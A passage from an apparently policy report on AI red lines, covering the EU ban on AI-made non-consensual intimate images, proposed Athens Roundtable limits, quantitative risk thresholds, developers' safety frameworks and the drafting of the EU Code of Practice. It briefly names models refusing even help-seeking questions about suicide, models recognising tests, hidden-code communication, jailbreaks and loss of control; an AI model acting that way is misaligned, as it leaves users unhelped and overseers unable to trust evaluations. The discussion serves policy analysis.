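The bans took less than four months from the Council's first text to signature, and less than nine months to application. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The bans moved quickly partly because they were in a bill with a deadline. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes intense pressure to finish before 2 August, when obligations the bill was meant to delay would otherwise have applied. A new red line proposed by itself would probably take longer. The votes also don't measure support for the bans, since members were voting on the whole bill.

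Accounts differ on who started the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, credits the Council with introducing it first. UA.News credits Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament. Both could be right, since a member can campaign for an idea well before any institution adopts a text.

### What changed in the text, and what developers contributed

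Parliament's version covered images and videos and exempted systems with effective safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material and exempted systems with adequate safeguards. The final text covers both kinds of material, adds audio, and sets separate prohibitions for providers and deployers.

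A provider, the company that supplies an AI system, may not market a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not market a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make it without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the system from making the material and correct any misuse that comes to light.

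A deployer is anyone who uses a system for more than personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers break the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material. If a private person makes such an image of a neighbour, that is mainly a matter for criminal law.

AlgorithmWatch got much of what it asked for in April. The final text defines consent precisely, doesn't ban depictions of people who don't exist, and limits liability to systems without adequate safeguards. It also asked for protection for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to modify. Under the recitals, authorities should consider how a developer released a system when they judge the developer's response to misuse. AlgorithmWatch also wanted apps to obtain consent whenever users edit pictures of real people, with exceptions for art and satire, but the recitals mention ways of collecting consent only for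 systems intended to make intimate material.

Developers had little visible influence on the decision to protect people from these images. The recitals don't cite any developer's test results, and legislators hardly needed them, because the images were already circulating in public. Developers' knowledge matters more for judging whether safeguards are adequate. The recitals list developers' techniques, such as cleaning training data, training a model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it.

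The most careful developers thus help set the standard for the others. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann note that most large general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, already have safeguards against such images. The ban probably requires the companies behind these systems to do much of what they already did voluntarily.

For deployers, the ban works as a red line, since no benefit justifies making such an image without consent. For providers of general-purpose systems, it is closer to a duty of care. A company with adequate safeguards doesn't break the law when one user gets around them. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann defend this standard because nobody can guarantee that safeguards will stop every attempt. That seems right, because a strict rule against any forbidden output could keep every capable image generator off the market.

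The precise wording also left gaps in the ban. The recitals limit it to depictions of listed body parts or sexually explicit activity, and they exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. A fake picture of a politician in a bikini, like the one of Busch, would therefore probably fall outside the ban that the Grok scandal helped to bring about.

### The first day of the ban

Nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on 2 December, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by UA.News. Fifteen months after the AI Act's deadline for appointing national regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

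The Commission did act that day, asking Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Breaches of the ban carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. But the Commission's guidelines on what the ban covers were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Legislators had named the protected area within months, but many of the authorities supposed to protect it were not ready.

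### What other lawmakers protect

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a much looser provision in its AI convention. Randolph and Rotenberg summarise it as urging countries to consider the need for moratoriums or bans on AI systems that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These are three very broad areas, and each government decides which uses threaten them. A government could comply by considering the need for bans and then banning nothing. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is more specific and names mass surveillance and social scoring as practices to prohibit, but it is not a binding treaty.

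Some newer rules define the area they protect by a relationship between two parties. China's rules on human-like AI services, which date from July 2026, concern people talking to a machine that behaves like a person. In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone, a rule that concerns workers whose employer has power over their income. It limits how an employer may reach a decision, regardless of what the model can do.

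### The seven domains from Athens

The experts at the Athens Roundtable considered a wider range of risks than most legislators have. The Future Society sorts their ideas into seven domains, each with proposed limits such as these:

- Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety: AI must not encourage self-harm, suicide or harm to others.
- Loss of control: AI must not update its own weights in real time.
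- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats: AI must not give instructions that help malicious actors develop such weapons.
- Cyber-offensive capabilities: developers must not deploy models that can communicate through hidden codes.
- Autonomous control of critical infrastructure: AI may recommend actions on a power grid or water system, but a person must be involved in carrying them out.
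- Autonomous weapons and military escalation: AI must not select or attack human targets without meaningful human control.
- Human rights and justice: AI must not decide criminal sanctions.

Only some of these, such as childhood and fair trial, are areas of human life. People value them, and a legislature can choose to protect them. "Loss of control" is a way a technology could go wrong, and it threatens almost everything people value. For domains like this, regulators depend more on what developers know about their models.

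The participants discussed several limits to protect children beyond the one on self-harm. Publicly deployed systems must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material. AI systems must not prompt children to hide their conversations from their caregivers. Companies would also have to assess a model's effects on children's rights before it could interact with minors, under rules about as strict as those for medicines.

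The Athens limit on child sexual abuse material is stricter than the EU's. Read literally, "must not be able to" rules out even a model that produces the material only after someone has broken its safeguards. But according to the same Athens account, no safeguard can withstand every jailbreak. The EU's wording, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, is weaker but easier to enforce.

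The Athens limit on court decisions covers criminal sanctions and other legal decisions that change a life, such as separating children from their parents. AI could still inform such a decision, but a person would have to supervise and review it, and those affected would need a real way to challenge it. The EU's AI Act is less restrictive. It treats AI that helps judges as high-risk, which makes it subject to safety requirements that now apply from December 2027. A judge who accepted nearly every AI recommendation might still satisfy a rule that requires human review, so the Athens limit would also need a way to check that the review is real.

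### Terms that are hard to prove

Some protected areas are much harder to define than others. An investigator can usually see from a picture whether it shows an identifiable person naked. But to prove illegal manipulation under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, an authority must show that a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique materially distorted someone's behaviour, that the person took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely.

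Participants in Athens saw the same difficulty. They disagreed over what counts as "material" manipulation and over how to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm. Such harms differ from person to person and often appear late. Several participants feared that if regulators had to wait for the quantifiable evidence industry wants, nobody would ever address some of these harms.

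One reply is to measure persuasion directly. The Athens account suggests uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what AI achieves by itself. If a model persuades far more effectively than people do, a regulator could stop its release without tracing harm to a particular user. This approach would fit the proposed ban on systems with "superhuman persuasion". The studies would help less in a lawsuit over one person's breakdown, because an average effect across many people doesn't prove what happened to one of them.

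Another option is to ban conduct that leaves evidence. Participants singled out secret loyalty, where a company covertly designs a system to serve the company's interests instead of the user's. Investigators could look for evidence of this in design documents and training data. They could also find messages in which a chatbot tells a child to keep a conversation secret. Such narrow bans would miss some manipulation, but authorities could enforce them.

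Regulators also don't always wait for extensive proof. Randolph and Rotenberg point out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after just a few deaths. The comparison is more helpful for obvious physical dangers than for manipulation, because everyone could see that lawn darts had caused the deaths.

### Bans that cover too much

A ban can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. In Athens, some participants wanted strict bans to keep children safe. Others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's rights to free expression and association, or keep them from learning to live in a world full of AI. Children without access to chatbots also can't use them as tutors, although participants disagreed about how valuable that tutoring is.

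For example, a developer could comply with the proposed limit on self-harm by making its model refuse to discuss suicide at all. A teenager who asked it where to find help would get no answer. The limit would work better if it covered only encouragement of self-harm and instructions for it, and if regulators tested whether the model still gave useful support.

The EU's intimate-imagery ban is narrow. It applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people, leaves room for consent and medical uses, and lets providers develop the technical capability to make images. Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material, but the recitals still allow legitimate compliance testing. EU legislators explain in the recitals why they consider the remaining interference with free expression proportionate, which they could do because they knew exactly which material they wanted to prohibit. A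 ban on AI "that harms children's development" would be much harder to justify this way, so general restrictions on children's access need stronger evidence than a ban on one kind of output.

Participants in Athens raised another obstacle, which is that companies may respond to a ban by threatening to withdraw their services from a region. If they did, people there would also lose the useful parts of those services. Regulators should take this seriously when a rule is broad and expensive to follow, but it is a poor argument against a ban on using AI to undress people in images without their consent.

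### Exemptions for national security

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that runs live facial recognition at a protest may break Article 5, while an intelligence agency that does the same exclusively for national security falls outside the Act, even though the people watched have the same interest in privacy. The Council of Europe's convention also lets states exempt national security activities.

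Participants in Athens expected governments and companies to use similar reasoning to escape limits on the most powerful models. They could claim that superficial human oversight is enough because their country must win a race against its rivals.

One reply is that other law already covers part of this gap. Several participants wanted to apply the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI through litigation and court interpretation, without negotiating new ones. Several favoured the same approach for autonomous weapons, using international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. This has a good chance of working for weapons because those treaties already bind governments. It offers less protection against domestic surveillance, where people would depend on courts and human rights bodies to apply general rights to AI, often without knowing that an agency had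 watched them.

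## How does a protected area become a limit that can be tested?

A legislature can name bodily safety as a protected area, but nobody can test an AI model for its effect on bodily safety as such. Somebody first has to decide what could go wrong, how much risk of it is tolerable, what to measure, and what a developer must do about the result. For the earlier example of a model that can exploit flaws in water-system software, those decisions might look like this (the figures are only illustrative):

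| Step | Water-system example |
|---|---|
| Protected area | Bodily safety |
| Harm scenario | Criminals use the model to take over a treatment plant and contaminate the water |
| Risk tolerance | The chance that this makes 1,000 people ill must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Indicator | The share of simulated plants that the model can take over, given the tools an attacker would have |
| Capability threshold | One plant in ten |
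| Required safeguard | Filters that stop 99% of testers' attempts to use the model this way |

The threshold and the safeguard form an if-then rule. If the model can take over more than one plant in ten, the developer must have filters that stop 99% of attempts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call the measure of danger a key risk indicator and the measure of protection a key control indicator. They think a developer should explain why the two figures together keep the risk within the tolerance. It should also commit to pausing development or release if it can't reach the required level of protection.

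Without a scenario and a tolerance, nobody could tell whether one plant in ten is too strict or too lax. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. The harm also depends on how many people want to attack water plants and how well the plants are defended. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once they reach the top score, developers can train for the test, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

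Vague thresholds are no better. Several developers promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" (extra help) to somebody building a biological weapon. That is the right danger to guard against, but two inspectors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful.

In 2025, Murray and colleagues proposed a method for estimating risk from test scores. They choose scenarios according to the attacker, the target and the method of attack. They then use historical data to estimate how often people attempt such attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Experts judge how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each number, and a computer simulation combines the estimates and tracks their uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, using two benchmarks of hacking skill, and found that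 AI increased the risk across the types of attack they studied. In some scenarios it let attackers do new things, and in others it let them attack more often or with less skill.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. A developer that chose its risk tolerance after seeing the test results could pick one that its model already meets. Ziosi and colleagues also found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Scenarios left off the list are also left out of the risk estimate, which makes it too low.

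### Industries where a public agency sets the tolerance

In several older industries, public agencies set the tolerance, and operators or manufacturers have to show that they meet it. Examples are the British nuclear limits described earlier (1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per plant-year) and the American aviation limit.

Nuclear engineers can do this because they can break an accident into parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of two techniques, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a loss of power, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails.

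In an invented example of an event tree, a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of losing outside power in a given year. The backup generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, and when they fail, the operators can't restore cooling in time in 1 case out of 10. Multiplying the three gives a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of core damage by this route. Engineers repeat the calculation for the other routes and add up the results.

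Regulators can't simply copy this method for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, and they have records of how often pumps and generators break down. But people use a general-purpose AI model for an open-ended range of tasks, and its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. The catastrophes that a red line is meant to prevent haven't happened, so nobody can check the estimates against past disasters. Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker also adapts and looks for the weakest part of the system.

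AI regulators can copy the division of labour in nuclear regulation more easily than the precision of nuclear estimates. A public authority can set a tolerance and require the developer to show that it meets that tolerance, even if both sides' estimates are rough.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers don't describe any real threat. Suppose a public authority wants to limit the yearly chance of an attack that causes mass casualties. That chance is roughly

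**N × p × u**

where N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and u is the factor by which a model multiplies that chance. Simply adding up the attempts like this overstates the total very slightly, but with chances this small the error doesn't matter.

The authority sets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 for the yearly chance of a successful attack. Security agencies estimate that there are 50 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance without AI is therefore 50 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. A model that doubles every attacker's chances raises this to 1 in 10,000, the most the authority tolerates, so u, the factor by which a model multiplies those chances, may not exceed 2.

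If the agencies count only 25 attempts a year, the chance without AI falls to 1 in 40,000, and a model could multiply attackers' chances by 4 before the total reached the tolerance. The cap on u has doubled, although the model and the tolerance have not changed.

No party can set this limit alone. The developer can measure u by comparing people who use its model with people who don't, security agencies can estimate N and p from their intelligence, and a public authority has to set the tolerance. A developer might find that its model triples attackers' chances and still not know whether that is allowed, since 3 is above the cap of 2 but below the cap of 4.

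The agencies can also keep N and p secret and give the developer only the cap. Someone who knew the tolerance was 1 in 10,000 and the cap was 2 could work out that N × p is 1 in 20,000, but not how many groups the agencies are watching.

The formula is simple, and changing one assumption can change the answer a lot:

- **More attackers.** A model might make an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise never have tried. If the number of attempts rose from 50 to 100, the cap would fall to 1, and the model could not help attackers at all. This is why Barrett and colleagues count changes in the number of attackers as part of uplift.
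- **Safeguards.** Suppose the developer's safeguards keep half of the 50 attackers from using the model. The other half could then have their chances tripled before the total reached the tolerance, so the cap would rise from 2 to 3. A developer with a more capable model can therefore sometimes stay within the limit by controlling access more tightly.
- **A stricter tolerance.** The British nuclear limit is also 1 in 10,000, but it concerns the death of an individual, while this example concerns an attack that kills many people. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the strictest and loosest figures mentioned earlier were 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a million a year. With 50 attempts, the chance without AI is already 50 times the looser figure, so no useful model could bring the total below it.

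In that last case, the authority would have to limit the risk that a model adds, as in the wording Koessler and her co-authors suggested. If a model may add at most 1 in 1,000,000 to the yearly chance, then u may not exceed 1.02, which means that attackers' chances may rise by at most 2%. No trial of a practical size could detect a change that small. A very strict tolerance can therefore produce a limit that nobody can test, and the authority must then either ban the capability outright or accept a looser number.

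### What a laboratory trial can settle

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) shows how hard u is to measure. They studied 153 novices in a biology laboratory, using AI models from mid-2025, and estimated that AI multiplied the novices' success by 1.4 per task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made the novices less likely to succeed or more than doubled their success.

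If 1.4 were the estimate of u in the worked example, the trial would show that u is below a cap of 4, because the whole interval lies below 4. It would not show whether u is below a cap of 2, because the interval extends well past 2, even though the best estimate is well under it.

An attack involves many tasks, and u is the effect on the chance of completing all of them, so it differs from the per-task figure. If an attack needed five laboratory tasks in a row and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, the combined factor would be 1.4 to the fifth power, or about 5.4, which is above both caps. Applying the same crude calculation to the two ends of the interval gives a range from 0.2 to more than 120.

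Multiplying in this way could give a badly wrong estimate. It treats the tasks as independent, but people who do well with AI on one task may do well on the next for the same reasons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current risk models make the same assumption without good grounds. AI also can't raise the success rate by more than a quarter on a task that people already complete 80% of the time. An attacker has to obtain materials and avoid the police too, and AI may help much less with those steps. The participants were novices using AI models that are now more than a year old. Trained biologists might gain more or less from AI, and newer models may well help more.

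A regulator needs to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the cap is 2 and a proper study of whole attacks gives an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The developer can't prove that the model is below the cap, and the regulator can't prove that it is above, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that people who use risk estimates to enforce thresholds may need cautious assumptions and upper-bound figures. That seems right for a red line, because the public would suffer the consequences of a mistake. The top of the interval, not just the best estimate, would then have to be below the cap.

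Such a rule gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because the interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of participants. Hong and colleagues would have needed about three times as many participants to bring the top of their interval down from 2.62 to 2, with the estimate still at 1.4.

A trial of that size takes time, and the developer may have a new model before it ends. This is the main reason for using quicker indicators, such as a benchmark of laboratory knowledge. A trial can show what a given benchmark score means for real people, and the developer can apply the result to later models until the next trial. The comparison group will become a problem, though, because the spread of AI into ordinary work makes it harder to know how attackers would do without it. Recruiting people for a controlled trial may become the only way to find out.

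### Tolerable risk in developers' safety frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for twelve companies' safety frameworks, based on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale runs from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion was whether the company consults the public or seeks any available guidance from regulators when it sets its risk tolerance. The table gives each company's score on that criterion, on setting a risk tolerance more broadly, and overall.

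| Company | Consults regulators or the public on tolerance | Sets a risk tolerance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 3% | 10% |
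| Cohere | 0% | 3% | 8% |

Even Google DeepMind's score of 10% is generous, because the company received it for saying that it draws on good research and information shared through industry forums, rather than for consulting regulators or the public. Judging by their frameworks, all twelve companies chose the level of risk for everyone else without consulting them.

Most of the developers didn't set a clear level of acceptable risk either, and none gave both a probability and a severity of harm. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't give the probability of such harm that the company would accept. xAI set its line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, again without a probability. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk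 of severe harm" but didn't define the phrase.

The frameworks also contain little about N and p. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes in the world outside their models, such as what attackers can do. Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%. In the worked example, a company that watched only its own model would not notice that the number of attempts had doubled and the cap had halved. Governments hold most of that information, so this isn't entirely the companies' fault.

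Public bodies have not specified a probability either. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, without limiting how likely the event may be, and the EU's Code of Practice has signatories set their own criteria for accepting risk. A company that asked a regulator in 2025 for the highest acceptable probability might not have received a number.

There are other reasons to read the scores with care. Stelling and colleagues graded published documents, so a company that discusses its tolerance with officials in private would still get 0%. Their scores for Anthropic cover version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3, released in February 2026. Several of the researchers work or worked at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. The researchers describe their criteria as an ideal that no company currently meets, and say different evaluators might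 reasonably have given different marks.

Stelling and colleagues suggest two explanations for low scores in general. Sometimes companies haven't adopted good methods that already exist, such as independent risk committees. In other cases the methods may not exist yet, which may be true of estimating the probability of an AI-assisted attack. Asking a regulator or the public how much risk is tolerable is an existing method, so a company could do it even while the science is still poor.

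### The dispute over marginal risk

Some developers' frameworks let them judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other companies' models. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Google DeepMind added a marginal-risk provision in version 3 of its framework.

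The worked example illustrates the case for marginal risk. Suppose attackers can already use a rival's model that multiplies their chances by 4. With 50 attempts a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 5,000, twice the tolerance. If a second developer withholds an equally capable model, attackers will use the rival's, and the second developer will lose customers without making the public any safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

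The objection is that every developer can use the same argument. Suppose each new model raises attackers' chances by only 10% compared with the best model already available. Each developer can call its own contribution small, but after eight such releases attackers' chances will have more than doubled, exceeding the cap of 2. If one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the standard by which the others judge themselves.

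Anthropic's policy tried to meet this objection by promising that if the company lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in making the case for government action. That is more honest than quietly matching a careless competitor, but the public still faces the higher risk until a government acts.

Each argument is right for a different decision. A single company can't bring the total back down by holding back its own model, so it can reasonably ask what difference it would make. A public authority should look at the total, because it can act on every model at once, including the rival's. A red line that permitted whatever competitors had already done would allow any amount of harm, as long as each step was small.

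An authority can still limit added risk, as it would have to under a very strict tolerance, if it measures the increase from a fixed starting point. This could be what attackers could do without AI, or with the models available on a stated date. The 10% steps would then be counted together, so the eighth developer would have to account for the increases from the previous seven. Authorities would do well to record the starting point soon, because the world without AI is getting harder to observe.

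### Does a concrete limit drift away from the danger?

Even a well-designed threshold can stop reflecting the danger it was set to prevent. AI researchers raised this objection in the interviews mentioned earlier, which are described in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

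The interviews were about AI systems that automate AI research. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed, which is looser than an absolute prohibition. Participants were divided over red lines, but almost all favoured making companies' work more visible, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. Of the 25 participants, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so their doubts about red lines can't come mainly from thinking the danger is small.

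These numbers describe 25 people, not the whole field. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and the researchers found some of them through personal contacts. They also used Claude, an AI model, to sort participants' positions into categories.

Some participants doubted red lines. One researcher at a frontier company expected that checking compliance would be a nightmare. Another thought today's thresholds would look silly in hindsight, because AI systems might pass them without much happening. A former company researcher worried that a line could come too early, or too late to be useful.

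The objection that a concrete limit can stop matching the danger is more serious, because it applies even if everybody complies. OpenAI's framework has an unusually precise threshold for AI that improves itself. A model crosses it by producing a gain as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. A company could check that. But suppose AI took over most of the research and made it much cheaper without making it five times faster. Humans might understand less and less of the work, even though the threshold had not been crossed.

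One reply is that vague limits also drift, and outsiders find it harder to notice. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but outsiders can no longer tell what speed would make it act. If the document contains a number, they can at least see any later change to it. This is also the best defence of another participant's remark, quoted earlier, that red lines are a stupid but trustworthy supervisor.

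A stronger reply is to revise only the test, not the red line, and to record how the test follows from the red line. In the worked example, the red line is the tolerance of 1 in 10,000, and the test is the cap on u. If security agencies find that there are 50 attempts a year instead of 25, the cap must fall from 4 to 2 to keep the same tolerance. If the developer and the authority had agreed only on the number 4, without recording how they reached it, they would have no clear reason to change it when the agencies' estimate changed.

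This reply solves only part of the problem. For automated AI research, nobody has a convincing formula that connects a test score to the harm, so there is less to update. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also worried that risk modelling and AI testing have too few resources to keep up with new risks. Someone would have to pay for new trials, intelligence estimates and benchmarks as attackers and models change.

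An authority needs developers' reports to revise its tests, so the transparency that many of the interviewed researchers preferred would help. Mandatory reporting and red lines therefore work better together. To ensure that these revisions happen, an authority could give every threshold an expiry date, after which a developer could no longer cite it as evidence that a model is safe.

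## How did the EU and AI developers write a shared code?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which contains the incident-reporting deadlines described earlier, is the most developed case of a public authority and AI developers working out safety rules together. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025, with comments from developers, governments, academics and civil society. Its Safety and Security Chapter applies to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

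### What the AI Act leaves to the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks. Developers must also evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

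The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. It defines a systemic risk broadly, as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Legislators left it to the Code to help turn this definition into a list of risks.

Companies that use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the Act have less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would with other methods, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*.

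### Who wrote it and who had access

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Matthias Samwald led the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. One of their vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler. A fourth group dealt with transparency and copyright.

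The experts produced three drafts and a final text:

- September 2024: a public consultation closes with 427 submissions.
- 14 November 2024: the Commission publishes the first draft. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders are due to discuss it the following week, and they have until 28 November to comment in writing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).
- 15 January 2025: comments close on the second draft, which takes account of 354 submissions on the first.
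- 30 March 2025: comments close on the third draft.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the final Code, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

"Joint drafting" here means that developers commented on text that others wrote. But developers also had workshops led by the chairs and vice-chairs, which most participants did not. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) lists these workshops for model providers alongside the surveys and working-group meetings. It also lists meetings with representatives of member states and the European Parliament, but no workshops for civil society.

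The drafters had good reason to hold the workshops, because developers would have to run the tests and could explain which ones were feasible. A workshop was also probably a better place to press an objection than a meeting process with nearly 1,000 participants. Outsiders can compare an organisation's published comments with the next draft, but it is much harder to trace the effect of what a company said in a workshop.

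### The list of systemic risks

The code's first draft listed six systemic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text lists four.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
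| Manipulation | Listed | Listed if large-scale and harmful | Listed if it targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as loss of human oversight | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Listed if large-scale | Listed if large-scale and illegal | An example to consider |

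The biggest change concerns discrimination. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, asked the drafters to broaden this risk and said the qualifier "large-scale" was unnecessary (CDT, 2024). The drafters kept the qualifier and added "illegal". By the third draft, they had removed discrimination from the compulsory list.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the drafters now counted only risks that come strictly from a model's high-impact capabilities. CDT pointed out that the Act refers to international approaches that treat bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as risks, and argued that advanced models will greatly amplify existing risks because so many applications will depend on them.

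The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports both sides. It requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of advanced models, which favors the drafters because much weaker systems can also discriminate. But it also mentions a model's reach, which supports CDT's point about scale. Under the drafters' reading, a developer must now set measurable limits for the four listed risks, but it can examine discrimination and conclude that it doesn't qualify as systemic.

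Discrimination still appears in a longer set of examples that signatories must draw on when they look for other systemic risks. The set also includes loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The EU later banned AI systems for making the last two, so a risk that is optional in the Code can become a red line in law.

One other change reduced developers' influence on the list. The second draft's criteria for choosing risks included whether developers could assess them and whether developers, scientists or others had already shown how. A risk that nobody had studied would have had trouble meeting those criteria. The final criteria concern the risk itself, such as how fast it could develop and whether anyone could reverse the harm.

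In the second draft, the drafters explain their changes to the list without naming the participants who asked for them. CDT's request failed, but this doesn't prove that developers got discrimination removed from the list. The legal definition may have persuaded the drafters.

### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

Under the second draft, a developer would write its own framework for managing risk but would have to follow any AI Office guidance. The drafters also planned detailed performance indicators to help the AI Office check compliance. They suggested the indicators could track the safeguards in if-then rules like the one for the water-system model.

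The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which focused on clarifying and simplifying the text, no longer included the indicators. This may not have been a great loss. Some of the sample indicators for copyright, for instance, checked little more than whether a company had written the right document. But the drafters did not replace the indicators with a common measure of acceptable risk.

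The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, partly because the drafters merged some of them. For example, risk evaluation and decisions about releasing a model had separate commitments in the second draft but share one in the final text. The final text also weakened whistleblower protection, which had its own commitment in the second draft. A promise not to retaliate is now only one example of a healthy risk culture, although EU whistleblower law still applies.

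Under the final text, the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or somebody gets around its safeguards. It must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but it doesn't have to consult them.

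This leaves the central choice, how much risk to accept, with the company. The Act sets no risk tolerance that the drafters could have used, and as appointed experts they would have had little authority to choose one for the whole EU.

### What a signatory must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, contains the full procedure. For the earlier example of a model that can exploit flaws in water-system software, it would work roughly like this:

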